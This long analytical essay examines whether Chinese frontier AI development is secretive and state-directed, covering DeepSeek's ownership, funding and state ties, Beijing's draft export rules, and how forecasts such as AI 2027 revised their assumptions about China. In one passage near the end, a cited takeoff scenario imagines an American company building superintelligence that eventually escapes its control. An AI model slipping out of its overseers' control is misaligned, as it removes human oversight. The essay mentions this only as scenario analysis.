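No released Chinese model met the first condition at the time, because the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it required. Four models met the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover almost any successful model. R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far below the size limit, but its test scores in January 2025 would probably have put it in the top ten, so DeepSeek might have needed a licence to publish it under these rules.

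The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the size and ranking limits would apply to models trained on "important data", Beijing's term for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm JT&N, instead treats the use of such data as a separate reason for control, which fits ChinaTalk's account. The newspaper's version would cover far fewer models.

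The draft also bans models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defence systems.

The ministry denied that it was blocking open source. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, said that anything already public would be exempt and that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences once a company had registered. Six days after the announcement, an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release and foreign licensing, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company had confirmed this.

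The exemption gives companies a reason to publish quickly, before the rules are final. Moonshot released the full weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily Online, the website of the government's main newspaper, praised it as the largest open model in the world. This suggests that the government is not trying to stop open releases.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that, as of 20 November, companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies, but the scope of the rules was unsettled. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. This seems right. Until 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to be open. If the draft takes effect, they will need official permission to publish a frontier model, even if officials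 nearly always give it.

### Would secrecy come only at the end?

People who expected secrecy can reply that they meant only the last stage of a race, when a government believes it is close to a decisive weapon. On this view, Chinese companies will stop publishing when their models become dangerous.

The reply is consistent with everything that has happened so far, but it can't be tested until its supporters name a capability that would trigger secrecy. Hacking is the best candidate so far. If Z.ai's newest open model matches Mythos Preview at building software attacks, as the House committees' report suggests, a Chinese company has published a capability that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Beijing proposed its bans on AI hacking tools in October, so Chinese officials may have set a similar limit, only later.

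A change in behaviour would be easier to detect than a secret laboratory. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Observers of Chinese AI can look for similar gaps. DeepSeek lists contributors in its papers, so observers could check whether leading researchers have disappeared from them without turning up at another company. They could also compare chip purchases with published models, since a company that keeps buying chips but stops releasing models is probably using them for undisclosed work.

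Each of these signs also has innocent explanations. Researchers change jobs, and Z.ai and Moonshot may release their next models late because they have lost access to chips abroad. Licensing decisions would be clearer evidence. If Beijing refused permission for a model that its developer wanted to publish, neither a chip shortage nor the company's wish to charge for access could explain the refusal.

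Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons before any government tells them to. Several of their motives for publishing are strongest when they are behind and short of compute. A Chinese company that took the lead and had enough chips to serve its customers would have much more to lose by giving its model away. Its best models would then be as secret as OpenAI's, without any government project like the Manhattan Project.

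## Whether Chinese AI is directed by the state

Beijing's draft export rules would give officials a say in which models Chinese companies publish. That is a different power from deciding what the companies build, and the assumption of state direction concerns what they build. A government can have at least four relations with an AI laboratory:

- Directed: the government sets the laboratory's goals and decides what people and compute it gets.
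- Funded: public money pays for a significant part of the work, through grants, loans or shares that state bodies buy.
- Favoured: the government helps the laboratory without running it, for example with public praise, contracts or quick licences.
- Constrained: the government limits what the laboratory may do, such as what its chatbot can say or what it can sell abroad.

A laboratory can have several of these relations with the state at once, and American companies have some of them too. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House, and in June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Few people would conclude from this that Washington runs OpenAI, and DeepSeek should be judged by the same standard.

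| Relation | DeepSeek before January 2025 | DeepSeek by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | No known case | No confirmed case, but reported pressure to train on Huawei chips |
| Funded | Liang's hedge fund paid | State-linked investors supplied about 2% of the first outside round and 27% of the second |
| Favoured | Perhaps some local benefits | Invitations from Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, wide use by public bodies |
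| Constrained | Rules for chatbots | Also official screening of investors, limits on staff travel and export registration |

### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek started with High-Flyer's money and chips, and Liang still held nearly 90% of the company before the first outside investors arrived in 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Nobody has published evidence that a state research programme was behind R1.

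The government was, if anything, making business harder for High-Flyer, the company that funded DeepSeek. In May 2024 China's securities regulator issued stricter rules for algorithmic trading, which is how High-Flyer makes its money. The government would have been unlikely to do this if DeepSeek were its national AI project.

### Official attention after R1

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang sought comments on a draft of the government's annual work report. Chinese officials had therefore noticed DeepSeek a week before American investors did, probably because of V3. On 17 February, Liang, Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attended a symposium for private companies that Xi Jinping hosted.

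These invitations were a sign of official favour. Li was asking for advice, and Xi was showing support for private business in general after several hard years. Officials may have told Liang more in private, but there is no public evidence that they gave him instructions.

Officials also became more protective. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet its management and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The screening restricts DeepSeek, while the instruction to headhunters mostly helps it by making its researchers harder to hire away. Both measures suggest that officials now see the company as a national asset, but neither directs its research.

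### State money

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, and Liang put in the largest share, about 20 billion yuan. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, contributed around $150 million, or about 2%. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. Perhaps Liang resisted, or the fund lost interest. Either way, the government would hardly have needed to negotiate for a 2% share of the round if it directed DeepSeek.

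The fund bought its shares directly, can vote them and can sell at any time, while the other investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no votes, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*. Reuters could not verify this account. At a valuation of more than $50 billion, $150 million buys less than 0.3% of the company, so the fund cannot outvote Liang. But a small stake can matter if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The reports about DeepSeek's first round mention no board seat or veto.

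The state's share grew quickly. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). The Chinese news site DoNews, summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reported that about 27% of it came from state-owned investors. These investors included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-controlled investment banks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not published details of the round, but company registration records confirm that the two telecoms companies took part.

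The second-round investors put their money into a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site. If state-owned investors supplied 27% of that money, their stake is about 4.7% of the company. They have no votes, and neither do the private investors in the round.

By the definition above, DeepSeek is now partly state-funded, though R1 and V4 both came out before any of this money arrived. Liang also kept control of the company's goals. He repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some investors had been pressing him to find more ways to charge users.

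A stock market listing would give officials more influence over DeepSeek. The company has hired CITIC Securities, one of the state-controlled banks in its funding round, to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Chinese regulators can delay or stop a listing, and in 2020 they halted the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute.

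### Government and military users

Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Officials used them to help search for missing people, and doctors used them to draft treatment plans. Singer and Sheehan attribute the rush partly to provincial leaders who wanted to attract investment and look competent to their superiors. Private investors were more cautious, and venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

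This enthusiasm made DeepSeek famous in China but did not necessarily bring it much money or guidance. A city government can download the weights and run the model without contacting the company.

Military use is also hard to interpret. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries a Reuters report from June 2025, in which a senior State Department official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, which Reuters could not verify. Those mentions would not show that DeepSeek actively helped, because a contractor that installs its free model will also name DeepSeek in the paperwork. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutes,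 which would be evidence of such help, but offered no public proof.

Even if DeepSeek actively helped China's military, that would not amount to state direction, since American AI companies also work for their own military. Such help would be a good reason for Washington to restrict DeepSeek, but as of June 2026 the Commerce Department had not put the company on its trade blacklist, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The lack of a listing is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek helped, because Washington was also seeking trade concessions from Beijing.

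### The American case for state ties

The most detailed accusation came in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) claimed that a "CCP-linked company" owned and operated DeepSeek. The committee called the company's ties to government interests "significant" and cited corporate filings, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The filings describe Liang's control of both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, along with ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government helped found. The committee also noted that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou, according to CyberScoop.

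These ties are real, but most are weak evidence of state direction. Nobody disputes that Liang controls both companies, and this points to private ownership. Chinese cities set up development zones to attract technology companies of every kind, and belonging to one is a form of official favour. The committee also listed ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent among the state-affiliated firms linked to DeepSeek's infrastructure. By that standard, almost any large Chinese technology company would count as an arm of the state. The link to China Mobile is more serious because the government owns China Mobile. The committee said that DeepSeek's app sent American users' data through systems connected to China Mobile. China Mobile also invested in DeepSeek in 2026.

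Other parts of the American government have described DeepSeek differently. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order calls DeepSeek a privately owned company. The department was concerned that Chinese law gives the Chinese government extensive access to private companies' servers. This is a good reason to keep official documents out of the chatbot, whether or not the state directs the company's research.

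In September the NSA, FBI and CISA said that Chinese companies had probably carried out their distillation campaigns with the Chinese government's awareness, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the agencies had evidence that Beijing ordered the campaigns, they would presumably have used a stronger word than awareness.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions in 2025 about its privacy practices and chips. When the DHS order became public in October 2026, China's foreign ministry responded with a general complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security too far, as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

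### Pressure to use Huawei's chips

The closest thing to state direction in DeepSeek's record concerns its choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model.

If the report is accurate, officials had a preference about which chips DeepSeek should use, and the company lost months trying to follow it. But DeepSeek could give up when the attempt failed. It apparently still wants Nvidia hardware, since The Information, as summarised by DoNews, attributed the doubling of the October 2026 round partly to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek also has its own reasons to make Huawei's chips work, because it can't be sure of getting enough chips from other suppliers.

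### Control and growth

DeepSeek's closer relations with officials fit a pattern that Singer and Sheehan find in Chinese AI policy since 2017. They argue that when Chinese leaders feel behind in technology they loosen their hold on companies, and when they feel strong they tighten it. The state of the economy usually pushes them in the same direction. Singer and Sheehan divide the period into four eras:

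- 2017 to early 2020: the government published its AI plan, encouraged investment and wrote few rules. China's share of global funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.
- 2020 to late 2022: with confidence high, officials fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, regulated recommendation algorithms and took board seats at some technology companies.
- Late 2022 to early 2025: ChatGPT made China look behind while its economy was weak, so officials eased off.
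- Since early 2025: R1 restored confidence in AI, but the economy is still weak, so the two pressures conflict.

In April 2023, during the third era, China's internet regulator proposed making developers guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were much softer. Companies that took their orders from the state would have had little room to bargain like this.

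Three completed eras are a small sample for a rule, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which pressure would win in the fourth. So far the pressure for control seems to be gaining. The draft export rules of October 2026 are the kind of measure their account would predict after a technological success. But their cycle describes how tightly officials constrain companies, which is different from directing their research. Even during the crackdown, officials punished companies and limited their products but did not choose their research projects.

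### AI Plus and the programme for chips

Beijing does have goals for AI, mainly for how it is used. The AI Plus initiative, which leaders announced in 2024, aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services. Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", meaning a slogan that leaders use to say what they want while leaving officials and companies to work out how to do it. Liaoning province, for example, responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council made the initiative more formal and set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

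Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee in April 2026 that China was running several races at once: making models efficient, spreading their use, and putting AI into robots and other machines. This "embodied AI" is a priority of the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data.

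Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but for making chips. The government supports companies developing chipmaking equipment, and Huawei coordinates the factories and suppliers. Chinese-made chips had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors.

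Western writers who expected a state-led technological effort were therefore right about chips but wrong about models. Making advanced chips requires dozens of companies to solve problems together over many years, with no profit until most of them succeed, whereas a private hedge fund could pay for V3.

### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) wrote in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the national government shares the goal of achieving AGI with DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

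Chan's best evidence is the government's priorities. Under AI Plus, it measures success by adoption, and it has put little money into general models. State-linked investors supplied about $4.3 billion of DeepSeek's second round, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures. These are different kinds of spending, but a government that believed AGI would decide its future would probably have invested more.

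Hannas and colleagues base their claim about the national government on DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET study of Chinese research institutes. This is thin evidence of what the leadership wants. The rest of their paper offers better evidence. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main science funding body, lists AGI research in its 2025 guide for applicants, and several state institutes say AGI is their purpose.

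Part of the disagreement may come from translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense or simply general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Someone who takes it to mean AGI will find many more official endorsements of AGI.

The two positions are also easier to reconcile than they sound. The Chinese state can pay for some AGI research as one bet among many while giving most of its money and attention to chips and practical uses, and this seems the best reading of the evidence so far. If Chan is right about the government, DeepSeek is pursuing a goal the government doesn't share, which would be hard to explain if the state were directing it. If Hannas and colleagues are right, DeepSeek and the government share the goal, but that doesn't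 show that DeepSeek got it from the government.

### The state programme in Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues suggest that Western observers have been looking for state direction in the wrong place. They describe a state-directed programme in Wuhan that drew little attention abroad. In May 2021 Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a platform for AGI that China could build and control on its own. In November 2022 Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone.

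Researchers in the programme doubt that a system can reach general intelligence by learning from text alone, and think it has to act in a real or simulated environment. The second institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", in which many AI agents stand in for a city's people. A researcher on the project described a virtual society of millions, which officials could use to test the effects of a policy. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, said the simulator could also monitor people's movements. The developers want to build the Party's values into the system from the start.

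The programme fits the definition of direction well. State institutes set the goals, public bodies supply the compute, and the government intends to copy the results elsewhere if they work. It is much less clear that the programme is competitive. The Academy's model, Zidong Taichu, reportedly has 100 billion parameters, about a seventh of V3's size, and it does not appear in the main comparisons of frontier models.

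The computing centre that hosts it had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals roughly 400 H800s, while DeepSeek used 2,048 for V3. Planners expected Wuhan as a whole to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, about 15 times the capacity of V3's cluster, but that total is spread across several networks of centres and shared by many kinds of users. The Wuhan AI centre alone served about 300 companies.

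Hannas and colleagues relied largely on Chinese newspapers, official notices and the institutes' own websites, whose publishers have every reason to make local projects sound impressive. Their study is strong evidence of what the state is trying to do but weak evidence of how well it works. It is also consistent with the possibility, uncomfortable for supporters of state direction, that by 2025 the laboratories the Chinese state directed most closely were not the ones that worried Washington.

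### Signs of a central project

Beijing could still take over its private laboratories, as the scenario *AI 2027* imagines. Meetings with Xi, official praise and state shareholdings would be poor evidence of this, because they are all common in Chinese business. Other changes would be much harder to explain in any other way:

- Merged laboratories: officials combine the leading companies or transfer their best researchers to one organisation.
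- Pooled compute: officials take chips from several companies and use them for one training run.
- Control of decisions: the state gains a majority of votes, or a veto over research, at a leading developer.
- Public payment for training: the government budget covers the cost of a frontier model.

No general merger had taken place by late 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent were still developing competing models that autumn, though a transfer of a few dozen researchers could have gone unnoticed.

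China has a national computing network, C2NET, which includes Wuhan's centres. Hannas and colleagues connect it to a policy of sending data from the wealthy east to inland regions for storage and processing. The network could help officials pool compute later, but its stated purpose is to spread work across the country, and no public evidence shows that anyone has used it to train a single frontier model. Huawei's allocation of scarce chips also points away from a central project. By Liang's leaked account, DeepSeek got fewer chips than the larger internet companies, whereas a government that had chosen it as a champion would have given it priority.

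The state's biggest step so far has been to invest in DeepSeek's second funding round, but those investors have no votes, and Liang decides how to spend the money. Pooling compute would be harder for Beijing than for Washington, because the Chinese government cannot requisition the Nvidia chips that its companies rent abroad.

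## How scenario authors changed their assumptions afterwards

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined Beijing starting to nationalise Chinese AI research in the middle of 2026. By that November nobody had reported any such programme, and the forecasters have to decide what to do with the claim. Writers who had pictured a slower or more secretive China have faced the same choice since R1. When evidence goes against a forecast, its author can respond in at least four ways:

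- Change a number: the author keeps the story but moves an estimate, for example by cutting the expected Chinese lag from a year to six months.
- Change a mechanism: the author gives a different account of what produces the outcome, for example that China keeps up by distilling American models, when the earlier account had spies stealing them.
- Add an explanation: the author keeps the claim and explains why the evidence is an exception, for example that DeepSeek had stocked up on chips before the controls.
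- Change nothing.

Each of these can be reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how far a view should move:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose an analyst in 2024 was 75% confident that Chinese models would stay a year or more behind, and thought a model like R1 was one-fifth as likely to appear if that was true as if it was false. After R1, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 38%. Someone who claimed only that the Chinese government had no AGI project should hardly change their view, because a hedge fund could have built R1 whether or not the government had one. Explanations added afterwards are harder to judge. They deserve more weight when there is separate evidence for them and when they imply something that could turn out to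 be false.

### China in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 was published 73 days after R1, so it had already taken R1 into account. The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as companies with strong AGI projects and explains that the scenario uses DeepCent to avoid singling one out.

By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 3 million H100s, which is twice what it had a year earlier. The authors expected the extra 1.5 million to come from three sources:

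- 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which smugglers bring in, worth 450,000 H100s
- 2 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, worth 800,000
- about a million legal imports such as the H20, worth 250,000

China's leader, who until then has distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, commits the country to AGI. Its AI companies start sharing ideas, and over the following year their best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for the researchers, and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

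In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is an unreleased model that triples the speed of research on algorithms at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Chinese leaders approve the theft because their own researchers have weaker models and are falling behind. By then 40% of China's AI compute is in a Centralized Development Zone, and OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the scenario.

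*AI 2027* drops the assumption that China lags by a year or more. It keeps secrecy and state direction but moves both into the future. In its scenario, Chinese AI starts as the private, competitive field that produced R1 and becomes a closed national project only after the country's leaders take AGI seriously. Aschenbrenner had expected much the same "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, but *AI 2027* adds a date, so the idea can be checked.

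### The argument from compute

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. AI Futures Project, which wrote it, replied in *Why America Wins*, whose title reflects the group's belief that compute would decide the race. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

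They also estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. These figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), which would slightly widen the existing five-to-one gap, although the authors concluded that it would stay the same size.

A five-to-one American advantage in compute seems too large for the scenario's three-to-six-month lag. The explanation given was that no company has all of its country's chips. Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek "barely has 1%". The scenario assumed that China would pool 10 of its 15 percentage points in one national project, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

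They called their assumptions conservative because they assumed China would centralise "almost all of its compute" and the United States hardly any. But 10 points out of 15 is only two-thirds. In the scenario itself, the CDZ has 40% of China's compute, or 5 to 6% of the world's, yet the AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario puts it at 10%.

The forecast depends heavily on pooling, as a rough conversion from compute to time shows. Suppose a follower knows the same methods as the leader and trains in the same way, but has $R$ times less compute. It reaches the leader's present level once its effective compute has grown $R$-fold:

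$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

Here $G$ is the yearly growth in effective compute from more chips and better algorithms. If each contributes a threefold gain a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, $G$ is 9. The table applies this to the shares the authors gave, plus one invented case in which a single Chinese company has a third of the country's chips.

| Case | Chinese share of world compute | American share | Ratio | Implied lag |
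|---|---|---|---|---|
| China pools, as in the forecast | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 | 2–4 months |
| One company has a third of China's chips | 5% | 15–20% | 3–4 | 6–8 months |
| DeepSeek against OpenAI | 1% | 5–10% | 5–10 | 9–13 months |
| DeepSeek against the expected American leader | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20 | 15–16 months |

If growth is slower, at fourfold a year, the pooled project lags by 3.5 to 6 months, almost exactly the authors' forecast, and DeepSeek lags the future American leader by about two years. The AI Futures Project used more detailed models, but in any model where compute decides the race, China falls much further behind if it does not pool. Pooling more would also help China a great deal. If it combined all 15 points and the American leader stayed at its 2025 level of 10 to 15%, China would be level or ahead.

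As far as anyone outside knows, China did not pool its compute as the scenario forecast. The scenario was still about right on the lag, as China's best models in 2026 were generally four to eight months behind. Its figures may also have overstated DeepSeek's compute. By its count of Chinese chips, 1% of world compute in mid-2025 was at least 100,000 H100s, about five times what the company had a year later, according to Liang's leaked remarks.

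Several things could explain why Chinese models stayed closer than this calculation implies. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, some Chinese companies have far more chips than DeepSeek, and distillation lets a follower use a competitor's work. The authors argued that "algorithmic secrets are leaky", since companies learn from each other's papers, models and former employees. If that is why China kept up, compute matters less than they thought, and a pooled Chinese project could do better than they forecast.

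### How the authors explained R1

The AI Futures Project treated R1 as an exception. It wrote that DeepSeek's real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion than $6 million, and that DeepSeek had succeeded because it bought many chips just before the controls took effect. It expected such successes to be "harder to come by" with the controls in place.

The cost comparison confuses the cost of a company's hardware with the cost of a single training run. The early stock of chips is a better explanation and has good evidence behind it. It also led to a testable prediction, which has held up poorly so far. Z.ai and Moonshot had no hedge fund's stockpile, yet in 2026 they released models that trailed the frontier by only months. They may have used smuggled or rented chips, which export controls were also meant to stop.

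The group's argument about researchers was weaker. In its forecast of how AI speeds up AI research, a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times faster, because compute becomes the bottleneck. The group concluded from this that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". But if returns diminish at a steady rate, progress is proportional to talent raised to the power of about 0.47, and an advantage of two to four times would make algorithmic progress 40 to 90% faster. If compute becomes the bottleneck only later, the early gains would be even larger.

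The authors' claim depended on timing. They expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, when China would still depend on smuggled chips. They agreed that if this happens only in the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position". By then it might make enough advanced chips of its own, although strict enforcement of the controls could delay that chip production until the late 2030s.

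### What had happened by late 2026

The scenario's best claim about China in mid-2026 was that it would be six months behind. U.S. government tests had put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind. The scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of compute is also plausible and matches a 2025 RAND estimate.

The scenario's chip sources look less accurate. Nvidia's legal sales had reportedly dried up by May 2026, and Huawei's planned 2026 output of its newer 950PR chips was worth less than half of what the scenario expected from the company. The scenario's list also omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which became one of their main sources of compute.

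Nationalisation had not started. In July 2026, about when the scenario's General Secretary orders the companies to share their work with each other, Xi Jinping was encouraging countries to share open-source technology. State-owned investors bought into DeepSeek that autumn without getting any voting rights.

*AI 2027* could still be defended on the grounds that its story is running late. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace. At that pace, China's awakening, which the scenario placed about 15 months after publication, would come after about 23 months, in early 2027. This defence is fair because Chinese leaders in the story are reacting to what AI can do. But if no merger of companies or pooling of chips has begun by the middle of 2027, slower progress in AI will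 no longer explain the delay.

In its review of 2025, the AI Futures Project did not grade the scenario's claims about China, which was reasonable because most of them start in mid-2026. It quoted the sentence about OpenBrain's arms races against China and American competitors, but commented only on how much AI was helping researchers. It did revise its view of the American race, where the top companies were zero to two months apart instead of the predicted three to nine.

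Forecasters who had helped with the scenario's timelines drew a firmer conclusion. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) described China as "noticeably absent" from the year's events and took this as evidence against China having a major role. That doesn't follow, because China does very little in the scenario before mid-2026. A secret programme would also look quiet from outside, as FutureSearch partly acknowledged. DeepSeek released V4 later that month.

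Censorship may be an earlier sign than a merger. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests watching which discussions of AGI Chinese censors remove and which level of government makes those decisions. Heavy censorship could mean that officials take AGI seriously, though they also censor many subjects for other reasons.

### A co-author's later scenario

Romeo Dean, one of the five authors, gave China a much larger role in his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which he posted on LessWrong as romeo (2025). He described how he expected AI to develop if automating all coding took until early 2033. He wrote it over three Sundays and warned that it was not very well researched.

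Beijing again becomes alarmed in late 2026, but responds by subsidising chips. Government spending on the supply chain rises from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion, or from 1% to 3% of the national budget. The money goes to chip designers, factories and makers of chipmaking equipment, such as Huawei and SMIC (China's largest chip manufacturer), which become the country's "AI National Champions". The government does not merge the AI laboratories or move their researchers to a nuclear power plant at this stage.

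In the scenario, China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots by the end of the decade, and five times behind in capital and compute. It then closes the compute gap. In 2031 it mass-produces chips with its own extreme ultraviolet lithography. This method prints the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML has mastered it.

The outcome depends on how quickly AI improves after 2033. If a breakthrough in algorithms produces superintelligence within months, an American company builds it first and eventually loses control of it. If progress takes about 18 months and depends on data from widespread use of AI, China's factories and robots give it the lead. In that version, the United States and China sabotage each other, and China wins the war that follows.

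The timing is optimistic for China even by Dean's own numbers. In early 2031 China makes half as much computing power as the Western supply chain, adjusted for quality. By early 2034 Chinese output has grown eightfold and Western output fourfold, which would make them equal, but he writes that China is ahead. He later added that experts had persuaded him China's domestic lithography would take longer, and that the scenario's dates were now nearer his 30th percentile than his median.

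Even so, there is good evidence that the assumed mechanism changed. In April 2026, Chan told Congress that the chip effort was China's nearest equivalent to a Manhattan Project. Five months earlier, Dean had described chips as central to Beijing's plans. Dean also applied the AI Futures Project's own condition that AI arriving later favours China. Neither R1 nor any other Chinese model was the main reason for the change.

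### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In January 2025, Amodei called a world in which China got millions of chips "bipolar" and one in which it did not "unipolar". In May 2026, his company, Anthropic, published *2028*, which also describes two futures, one good and one bad for democracies, and says that policy in 2026 will largely determine which one happens.

In the good scenario, Washington tightens export controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. Capabilities that appear in 2028 reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind but cheaper, and Chinese companies win customers around the world by running the models in data centres that Huawei and Alibaba build abroad.

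In Anthropic's good outcome, the lead over China was now a year or two, whereas in Amodei's unipolar world China had no comparable models, at least for a time. The company also gave distillation a central place in its analysis, though Amodei had deliberately left it out in 2025, taking "no position" on it. It named remote access to chips as a gap in the export controls, citing a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

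Amodei had also expected the gap in chips between DeepSeek and American companies to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters. Anthropic thought the gap between the two countries was widening. Citing an analysis of the companies' plans, it estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it put the American lead in models at "at least several months." Amodei had judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, so the wider compute gap had not clearly lengthened the lag.

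Anthropic attributed this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. There is separate evidence for all three, including an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, so the explanation is more than an excuse. But it is unclear how much of China's closeness depends on them. Anthropic cited a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened the controls. By the conversion above, that advantage gives a lag of 13 months, or 21 if effective compute grows fourfold a year, which is within Anthropic's range.

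But closing the loopholes would produce such a lead only if they are the main reason China has kept up. Published research, job moves and the talent of Chinese engineers would still help China. Anthropic credited that talent but did not estimate how much each factor contributes. Its bad scenario, with China a few months behind, is close to its description of 2026, so Anthropic was in effect calling the existing lag a failure.

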